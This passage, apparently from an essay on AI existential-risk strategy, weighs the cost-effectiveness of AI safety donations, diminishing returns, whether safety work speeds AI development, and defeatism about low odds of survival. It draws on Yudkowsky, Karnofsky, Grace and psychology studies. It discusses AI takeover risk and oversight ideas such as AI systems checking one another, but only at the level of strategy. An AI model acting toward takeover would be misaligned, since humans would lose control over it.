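SIAI became MIRI in 2013. In a conversation about its strategy published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to a careless AI project at the last minute. He thought the project would need to have taken safety seriously from the beginning, though it didn't have to be MIRI's own. By 2025 he and Soares were warning the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No small team has built a Friendly AI, so anything SIAI's early donors achieved was achieved in other ways, such as by drawing people into the field. An estimate of SIAI's chance of building a Friendly AI would not have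 included those effects.

### A calculation that gives 21 lives per dollar

Two workshop participants tried to meet the demand for numbers with a model described in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. In the model, one randomly chosen AI researcher has the insight that leads to powerful AI. Humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously and dies out otherwise. A donor can therefore lower the risk by paying for papers that persuade researchers to care about safety.

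The model puts the risk from AI at 10%. It assumes that 100 good papers would persuade 30% of researchers who don't yet take safety seriously, and that each paper costs $100,000. The fall in risk per dollar is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{100 \times 100{,}000} = 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

With seven billion people alive, that saves 21 lives for every dollar. (The post's figure of "a little over two" is a slip.) The cost works out at $333 per microdoom, over 100,000 times better than bed nets. The result was so enormous that the author was "instantly suspicious", but he couldn't find an error large enough to change the conclusion.

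Yudkowsky thought the error was obvious, because worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher how to build a safe system, and the researcher may not be good enough to do it. If one researcher gives up, someone else destroys the world a little later. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a pack until the ace of spades turns up. Persuading researchers only delays the disaster, unless somebody builds a friendly AI first, which is a harder problem. Other commenters added that careless projects would probably move faster than careful ones, and so would be more likely to finish first.

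The post's author replied that taking safety seriously meant handing the project over to experts in friendliness, and that he doubted these complications would change the result by orders of magnitude. The table shows the result if they do. The last row is a version of Yudkowsky's objection with invented figures.

| Assumption | Fall in risk for $10 million | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 points | $333 |
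| The papers persuade 3% of researchers instead of 30% | 0.3 points | $3,330 |
| As above, and a concerned researcher succeeds only 10% of the time | 0.03 points | $33,300 |
| The papers only delay disaster by a year, with a 1% chance that someone finishes a safe design in that time | 0.1 points | $10,000 |

Each tenfold change in an input changes the price tenfold, and it would take about five such changes to make the papers as expensive as bed nets. But however far the inputs are cut, the model still shows a fall in risk, because it doesn't allow for harm. It would show a benefit even if the papers annoyed researchers or encouraged careless people to start work on AI.

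### A calculation that nobody could check

In the discussion of Muehlhauser's response to Karnofsky, a commenter supposed that there was a 1% chance of a disastrous "intelligence explosion", a very rapid self-improvement by AI, within ten years, and that a team of brilliant mathematicians with $5 million might lower this to 0.8%. This reduction of 0.2 percentage points would cost $250,000 per 0.01 points, or $2,500 per microdoom. If the team lowered the risk only to 0.98%, the cost would be $25,000 per microdoom.

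The commenter chose these numbers to show that nobody could tell afterwards whether the project had worked, not to recommend it. He compared it with treating a group of obese older men who each have a 10% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. If only 5% of them have one, the treatment is probably working. A trial with about 430 men in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.8% with the same reliability, researchers would need about 35,000 worlds with the project and 35,000 without it.

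Donors can instead check intermediate results, such as whether a method makes today's models lie less. From these results, they can tell whether an organisation does competent work. They must still estimate how much such a result lowers the risk from a superintelligence, and nearly all of the uncertainty about the price of reducing that risk comes from this estimate.

### How far the estimates differ

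The next table compares the older calculations with Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion for the United States, would cut a 1% risk by a quarter.

| Estimate | Spending | Fall in risk | Cost per 0.01 points | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* | $10 million | 3 points | $33,300 | $333 |
| Commenter on SIAI's response, 2012 | $5 million | 0.2 points | $250,000 | $2,500 |
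| Participant in the 2010 dispute | $1 billion | 0.1 points | $100 million | $1 million |
| Jones, 2025 | $31 trillion | 0.25 points | $1.2 trillion | $12.4 billion |
| Price at which bed nets do equally well | – | – | $4 billion | $40 million |

The highest price is about 37 million times the lowest. Some of this difference is real, because Jones's figure is an average over a very large budget, and the first few million dollars could achieve far more per dollar than the last trillion. But nobody measured any of the reductions in the table. Funders who avoid such calculations still rely on judgement, as the leaders surveyed in February 2026 did when they chose which fields should get more investment.

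A donor who is unsure which row to believe should average the effect of a dollar across the rows, rather than the prices. That average depends mostly on the most optimistic row. If she gives the published workshop model one chance in a thousand of being right, and otherwise expects her gift to do nothing, her expected price is $333,000 per microdoom, which is still far better than bed nets. At one chance in a million, the price is $333 million and bed nets are the better choice. The break-even point is about one chance in 120,000. Few people can say whether their confidence in such a rough model is above or below that. Karnofsky made a similar complaint about SIAI in 2010.

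### When safety work makes things worse

An AI system that reliably does what its users want is safer but also easier to sell. Safety research may therefore bring more money into AI and make powerful systems arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare. Suppose a project raises the chance that alignment succeeds by one percentage point, but each year it brings powerful AI forward takes away research that would have raised the chance by half a point. If the project brings powerful AI forward by one year, it still raises the chance by half a point overall. If it brings powerful AI forward by three years, it lowers the chance by half a point.

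Companies would plausibly soon develop any profitable technique themselves, so a donor who pays for one hardly speeds up AI development. For the same reason, her gift hardly makes anyone safer. She does better to pay for research into failures that customers never see, because companies have little commercial reason to do that research themselves.

Safety work can also make a developer look responsible, and politicians may then see less need to restrict a company with a well-known safety team. Yudkowsky said in the workshop discussion that concern about safety is easy to display, since "you just put on a look of grave concern".

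In the invented example at the start, p(doom) was 24%. If a safety team raises the chance that alignment succeeds from 60% to 61%, p(doom) falls to 23.4%. But if the team's existence also makes a treaty less likely, and the chance that nobody builds powerful AI drops from 40% to 38% as a result, p(doom) rises to 24.2%. A drop of about 1.5 percentage points would be enough to cancel the benefit of the team's work.

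Defenders of safety teams can answer that refusing to fund them doesn't stop anyone from building AI. Someone in the workshop discussion similarly argued that careful researchers might finish first, and that without them careless ones will. This is a good answer unless a treaty has a real chance of success, in which case the donor has to weigh the benefit of a team's research against the cover it gives the companies. She may then prefer a group that does safety research outside the companies, because it gives them less cover.

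### Diminishing returns

The workshop model's estimate of $333 per microdoom applies only to the first $10 million. In the model, 100 papers persuade everyone whom papers can persuade, so further papers achieve nothing. The post argued that the field was then "very far from the realm of diminishing returns", since no organisation had the staff, expertise or money to produce much research. That argument is much weaker now that the leading AI companies employ their own alignment researchers.

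Returns usually fall as a field grows, since the easiest gains come first. A simple way to model this is to assume that every doubling of total spending lowers the risk by the same amount. (Yudkowsky used a rule of this shape in 2012, when he joked that the Earth gets a bonus equal to the logarithm of its number of rationalists.) If each doubling removes one percentage point, the price rises in step with the amount already spent:

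| Total spending rises | Extra cost of one percentage point | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| From $10 million to $20 million | $10 million | $1,000 |
| From $1 billion to $2 billion | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| From $100 billion to $200 billion | $100 billion | $10 million |
| From $400 billion to $800 billion | $400 billion | $40 million |

On these invented figures, a donor in the second row gets a hundredth as much for her money as one in the first, but both do better than they would by donating to bed nets. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to expect less from each dollar, but they don't by themselves show that a field has enough money. But if each doubling of spending removed only a thousandth of a percentage point of risk, the price would reach $40 million per microdoom when total spending was $400 million.

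Returns can also rise at first. A commenter on the workshop model thought persuading universities to work on friendly AI would be a massive win, because they already had many clever people and a system for funding them. A new field may need enough researchers to train students and check one another's results before any of them can make much progress.

A field can have more money than its good researchers can use. Another grant may then only raise salaries or move someone from one safety group to another, so even an organisation that does excellent work may have little use for the next thousand dollars. The workshop post's author thought that experts in friendliness would be essential, but that money wasn't what limited their number. According to Karnofsky's last comment on the GiveWell post, by January 2012 SIAI's representatives had implied that they could use more money but hadn't said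 how.

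## Whether low odds are a reason to give up

Someone could accept all the arithmetic about donations and still keep her money because she thinks humanity will fail whatever she does. This is a form of defeatism, the view that effort isn't worth making, either because success is too unlikely for effort to change anything or because one person's contribution is too small to count. Some people also worry that talking openly about low odds demoralises others and so makes the odds worse. That worry is about psychology, and it could be justified even if both defeatist claims are wrong.

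### What it is worth to double the odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. If we double them, we get 2 to 99, which is a chance of about 2%. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and doubling those gives 2 to 1, or 67%. In general, if the chance starts at $p$, doubling the odds adds

$$\frac{2p}{1+p} - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{1+p}$$

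Doubling the odds raises their logarithm, called the log-odds, by the same amount wherever we start. In base 2, that amount is one bit. The next table assumes that somebody will certainly build powerful AI and that failure kills all eight billion people.

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds double | Gain | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 8 million |
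| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 78 million |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points | 655 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 379 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 40 million |

So the defeatist is partly right. A project that doubles the odds of success adds about a seventeenth as much to the probability of success when that probability starts at 1% as when it starts at 50%. But the gain also shrinks when success is already very likely, and it never reaches zero. Even at 0.1%, the project saves as many lives in expectation as Gowers's mathematicians would.

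The value of a project also depends on what other people do. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. The first alone takes it only to 0.2%, but nine would take it to 34% and all ten to 51%. Each project therefore adds 17 percentage points if the other nine go ahead, but only 0.1 if none of them does. Someone who dismisses her own project because the chance is 0.1% today assumes that hardly anyone else will act.

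### When this model fails

Nobody has shown that a given amount of work multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Other simple assumptions give very different results:

| Chance of success before | Gain if the odds double | Gain if one necessary condition becomes a tenth more likely | Gain from a separate way to survive that works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 0.1 points | 5 points |
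| 50% | 16.7 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 4.7 points | 9 points | 0.5 points |

If several things must all go right, improving one of them achieves little while the others will probably go wrong, so this kind of project is worth least to a pessimist. A separate way to survive matters only when everything else fails, so it is worth most to her. (The 5 points may be optimistic, because whatever defeats the other methods may defeat the new one too.)

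When survival depends on several conditions, a project's value also depends on which one it improves. Suppose survival requires a reliable alignment method, which has a 1% chance of being found. Companies must also adopt the method and governments must stop careless rivals, and each of these is 90% likely. The overall chance of survival is then 0.81%. A project that doubles the odds of adoption raises it to 0.85%, while one that doubles the odds of finding the method raises it to 1.6%, a gain about nineteen times as large. If the method were impossible to find, defeatists would be right that work on adoption achieves nothing.

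A 1% chance of success can also describe very different situations. There might be a 2% chance that alignment is solvable, and an even chance that humanity solves it if so. Doubling those even odds to 2:1 would raise the overall chance from 1% to 1.33%. Or there might be a 1% chance that alignment is so easy that everyone will manage it and a 99% chance that nobody can, in which case effort adds nothing. Defeatists need to believe something like the second case, and a low overall chance isn't enough to establish it. People who infer from a late filter that every precaution has already failed elsewhere hold a belief of this kind.

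### "Death with dignity"

In a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He had come to think that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and he admitted that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that people instead try to raise humanity's log-odds of survival, and he measured their contributions in bits of dignity, one for each doubling of the odds.

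Yudkowsky's post appeared on April Fools' Day, so readers could treat it as a joke. But Ladish (2022) writes in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

Despite its name, the strategy is to keep trying, since accepting death quietly doesn't raise the log-odds of survival. Yudkowsky expected Chris Olah's research into what happens inside AI systems to produce, at best, a speculative warning that managers would ignore, but he still thought it better for humanity to have had the warning. He did think he could take some time off when the odds were much lower than even. He had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, which is near the point where doubling the odds adds most to that chance.

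Much of the post warns against acting as if a convenient assumption were true. A person might reason that if her scheme can't work, everyone will die anyway, so she should act as though it will work. Yudkowsky objects that people who do this once will do it again whenever they meet another unwelcome fact. If each assumption has a one in five chance of being true, after three she is planning for a world with less than a 1% chance of being real. He adds that such schemes usually do harm, and that they take resources from people working on the actual problem.

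A similar argument to the one he rejects is sound. Suppose a person is 90% sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% probability that it is 10%. A project that doubles the chance in either case adds about 1.1 percentage points on average, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the case she considers unlikely. She isn't pretending that the odds are good, because she weights each case by how likely she thinks it is.

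The mistake is to leave out the cases where the assumption is false. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a reckless scheme would add 20 percentage points if some assumption holds but take away 2 if it doesn't. Someone who takes the assumption for granted would expect a gain of 20 points, but if the assumption has a 5% chance of being true, the scheme lowers the chance of survival by 0.9 points on average.

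### Whether the odds are really that low

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky disputes Yudkowsky's starting point. He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of existential-risk research stops growing and produces no surprising insights.

He thinks AI systems of roughly human ability may be easy to align. They learn human concepts from huge amounts of text, so they may need only a little more training to do what their supervisors want. Fairly ordinary precautions might be enough, such as training some AI systems to point out dangers in others, or searching hard for situations that make a system misbehave. If that worked, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems could help with alignment research, find security holes before attackers do, and gather evidence of danger that persuades governments to act.

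Karnofsky takes three objections seriously. AI might become much more capable than its supervisors too quickly, even human-level ability might require dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might do irreparable damage even if most systems were aligned. He thinks each of these is less than 50% likely. But several objections that are each probably wrong can still make a strong case together. If each had a 40% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 22%, which is consistent with his "more than 10%" but still low.

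Leike's success in improving recent models with little extra training supports his view. But Karnofsky expected the outlook to worsen if developers began to reward systems for the results of long, unsupervised tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most.

The disagreement greatly affects how much a project is worth in the log-odds model. If the chance of success is 10%, doubling the odds raises it by about eighty times as much as if the chance is 0.1%. Karnofsky says he doesn't want anyone to relax, because he thinks extra effort is most valuable when things could go many different ways. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, he also rejects the common argument that we are doomed if transformative AI comes soon because nobody has yet worked out how to align an AI. Nobody has shown that alignment is impossible, and he thinks present methods might be enough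 with some luck.

### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Some people are defeatist only about politics. They think alignment research might work but see no point in trying to slow AI down, because they think nobody can. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) noticed a double standard among people who worried about extinction. They had hoped for years to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and when that proved hard, they dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious.

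She points out that humanity leaves many valuable technologies undeveloped, or develops them slowly, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of babies, geoengineering and nuclear energy. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

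These cases show that restraint is common, but AI may be harder to restrain than most of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers some further progress "already locked in" because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing facilities to train future systems (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). This investment is a reason to doubt that anybody could stop AI completely in the next few years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that anybody could slow it, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can do so at least briefly.

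A frequent objection is that if one company or country holds back, another will build the dangerous system anyway. Grace tests this with a simple game for two players. Building AI costs one unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a probability $d$ of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. Building alone is therefore worth

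$$10(1-d) - 10d - 1 = 9 - 20d$$

Since both players get zero if neither builds, a player gains by building alone only if the risk of disaster is below 45%. If the other player is already building, joining in is better than holding back at any risk below 90%. Between those figures, each player wants to do whatever the other does, so they could end up racing or both holding back, and communication might decide which. If disaster means a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, a player who builds alone expects to lose once the risk passes about 8%.

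Grace made up the payoffs, so we can't use them to predict what real companies will do. The result also depends on the players agreeing about the danger, because a company that puts the risk at 1% will want to build in either version. But the game shows that having a rival isn't always a reason to race.

Yudkowsky also argued that if the leading companies backed off, another company would destroy the world about a year later. Grace replies that a year could be very valuable, since safety research would continue and politics or public opinion might change. She suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay. If each extra year of research raised the chance of success by half a percentage point, a two-year delay would save 80 million lives in expectation.

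She doesn't claim to have shown that slowing AI down is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses that it is. By 2024, MIRI's staff had lost most of their hope in research, and the organisation's strategy update that year said that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority.

### Contributions that feel too small

The claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter fails for the same reason as the claim that no single vote matters. Psychologists have studied why people may still feel that a small contribution is useless.

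In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) describe experiments in which people judged that saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer people were at risk. People were less willing to send clean water that would save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to a camp of 11,000. The benefit is the same, but 4,500 people are 41% of the small camp and under 2% of the large one.

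Jenni and Loewenstein found something similar when they asked why people will spend more to save a named victim than an anonymous one. In their two studies, the main reason was that a named victim makes up a large share of the people at risk.

The refugee result is less secure than it once seemed. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to repeat the first two of the 1997 studies. FORRT's replication atlas entry on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* classes the outcome as mixed. Three attempts to repeat the first study failed and found the opposite effect.

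Thinking about those they can't help may also make people help less. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and invited them to donate some of it to a hungry child. Students who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two children and learned that their money would go to only one gave 20.2 kronor, about a quarter less. They may have given less because they disliked not knowing which child they would help.

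Västfjäll and colleagues therefore ran a study with 104 students, some of whom knew exactly which child they could help. On a scale from 0 to 7, students who saw only that child expected a "warm glow" of 3.3 from donating. When they also saw six children they could not help, they expected 2.5.

In a larger online study, 543 Americans rated the same feeling from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when they could help the only child, 50.8 when there was also one child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when there were six they couldn't help. The difference between the first and last figures is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pattern didn't hold in one comparison between separate groups, where people who could help two children expected slightly more warm glow when there was a third they couldn't help, although that difference could easily be chance. The larger study measured expected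 feelings, not donations, so the evidence that people give less comes mainly from the first 94 students and earlier work.

Other researchers have failed to find a related effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports that charitable appeals about one victim were no more or less effective than appeals about many. Paul Slovic, who worked on several of these experiments, still thinks the general pattern is real. In a later overview, *Valuing life* (2024), he writes that people value a life highly when it is the only one at risk, but less when it is one of many.

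We should be cautious about applying these findings to existential risk, because donors in the experiments save some people for certain while others go without help, whereas Gowers's mathematicians can't be certain of saving anyone. If people care about the share they save, they might be discouraged by saving an expected eight million lives out of eight billion, yet attracted by a one in a thousand chance of saving all of them. None of the experiments above compared these two descriptions of the same project.

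Even if people do feel discouraged in this way, that doesn't show their help is useless, because the aid saves 4,500 refugees in the larger camp just as it does in the smaller one.

### Whether bleak estimates discourage people

One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that making dignity the goal was emotionally equivalent to giving up. Another said the post had helped convince him to try to solve alignment himself.

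Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing, since most people associate the phrase with terminally ill patients who choose to die. He preferred the card-game expression "play to your outs", which means that a player who is losing badly works out which unlikely cards would still win the game and prepares for them. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail.

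Some readers thought Ladish's slogan had dangers of its own. Card players know which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who wrongly believes they have found the only way might do something drastic that ruins other ways. Ladish accepted the concern as legitimate. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for him personally, but much less sure that his own would suit people in general.

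These are anecdotes, and even a reliable finding that bleak forecasts demoralise some people wouldn't show that publishing them reduces research overall. If a low estimate makes 50 researchers quit but persuades 100 equally good ones to join, publishing it increases the amount of research.

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 gives some evidence of how an audience responds to the pessimists' case. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put questions and counterarguments to him for another 35 before the audience joined in. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people choosing a higher range and six a lower one.

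The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

After the talk, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, or about eleven more people. This is evidence against the view that frightening estimates make people fatalistic, but it is mild, because a person can easily agree that something should be a global priority and then do nothing. The survey didn't measure whether people felt hopeful, or whether they later donated, changed jobs or wrote to a politician. There was also no comparison group, Soares helped to write the study of his own talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

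The Harvard survey can't separate the effect of the danger from the effect of having something to do about it. A better test would give randomly chosen groups the same estimate of the risk, offer only some groups a practical way to help, and count how many people in each group acted.

A high estimate of the risk might also put people off because they would feel they had to act on it. Gowers writes that he resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he was afraid he would come to believe in it and find that trying to prevent it was worthwhile. If he concluded that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he wondered how he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian.

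If bleak estimates do discourage people, that is a reason to present them carefully, but not a reason to invent better odds or for anyone who already knows the odds to stop working. Yudkowsky argues that people who lie to keep others calm lose the ability to coordinate with them later, when they may urgently need to be believed. MIRI said in 2024 that it states its views bluntly because it thinks this has the best chance of success. It accepts that some people may ignore it or stop inviting it in the short term, and hopes to keep a reputation for straight talk.

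### The opposite danger

Encouraging estimates could do harm too, if people conclude that the problem will be solved without their help. Suppose experts announce a 90% chance of success, and the resulting complacency halves the odds, from 9:1 to 4.5:1. The chance falls to 82%, a loss of 8.2 points. If experts announce a 10% chance and despair halves the odds, the chance falls to 5.3%, a loss of 4.7 points. In this example complacency lowers the chance of success more than despair does, because the chance starts higher.

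Only six people in the Harvard survey lowered their estimates, too few to show whether reassurance has this effect. Much may depend on the wording. Hubinger could have presented his risk of more than 10% as a slightly less than 90% chance of survival, which means much the same but sounds far more reassuring. Clark is enthusiastic about what AI could do for humanity, but he writes that to consider it free of risk "would be an act of hubris or insanity".

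Forecasters could make both complacency and despair less likely by stating what they assume people will do. Greenblatt does this with his 7% figure, which is based on international coordination and heavy investment in safety. People may relax if they hear only that figure, or despair if they hear only his estimate for the world as it is.
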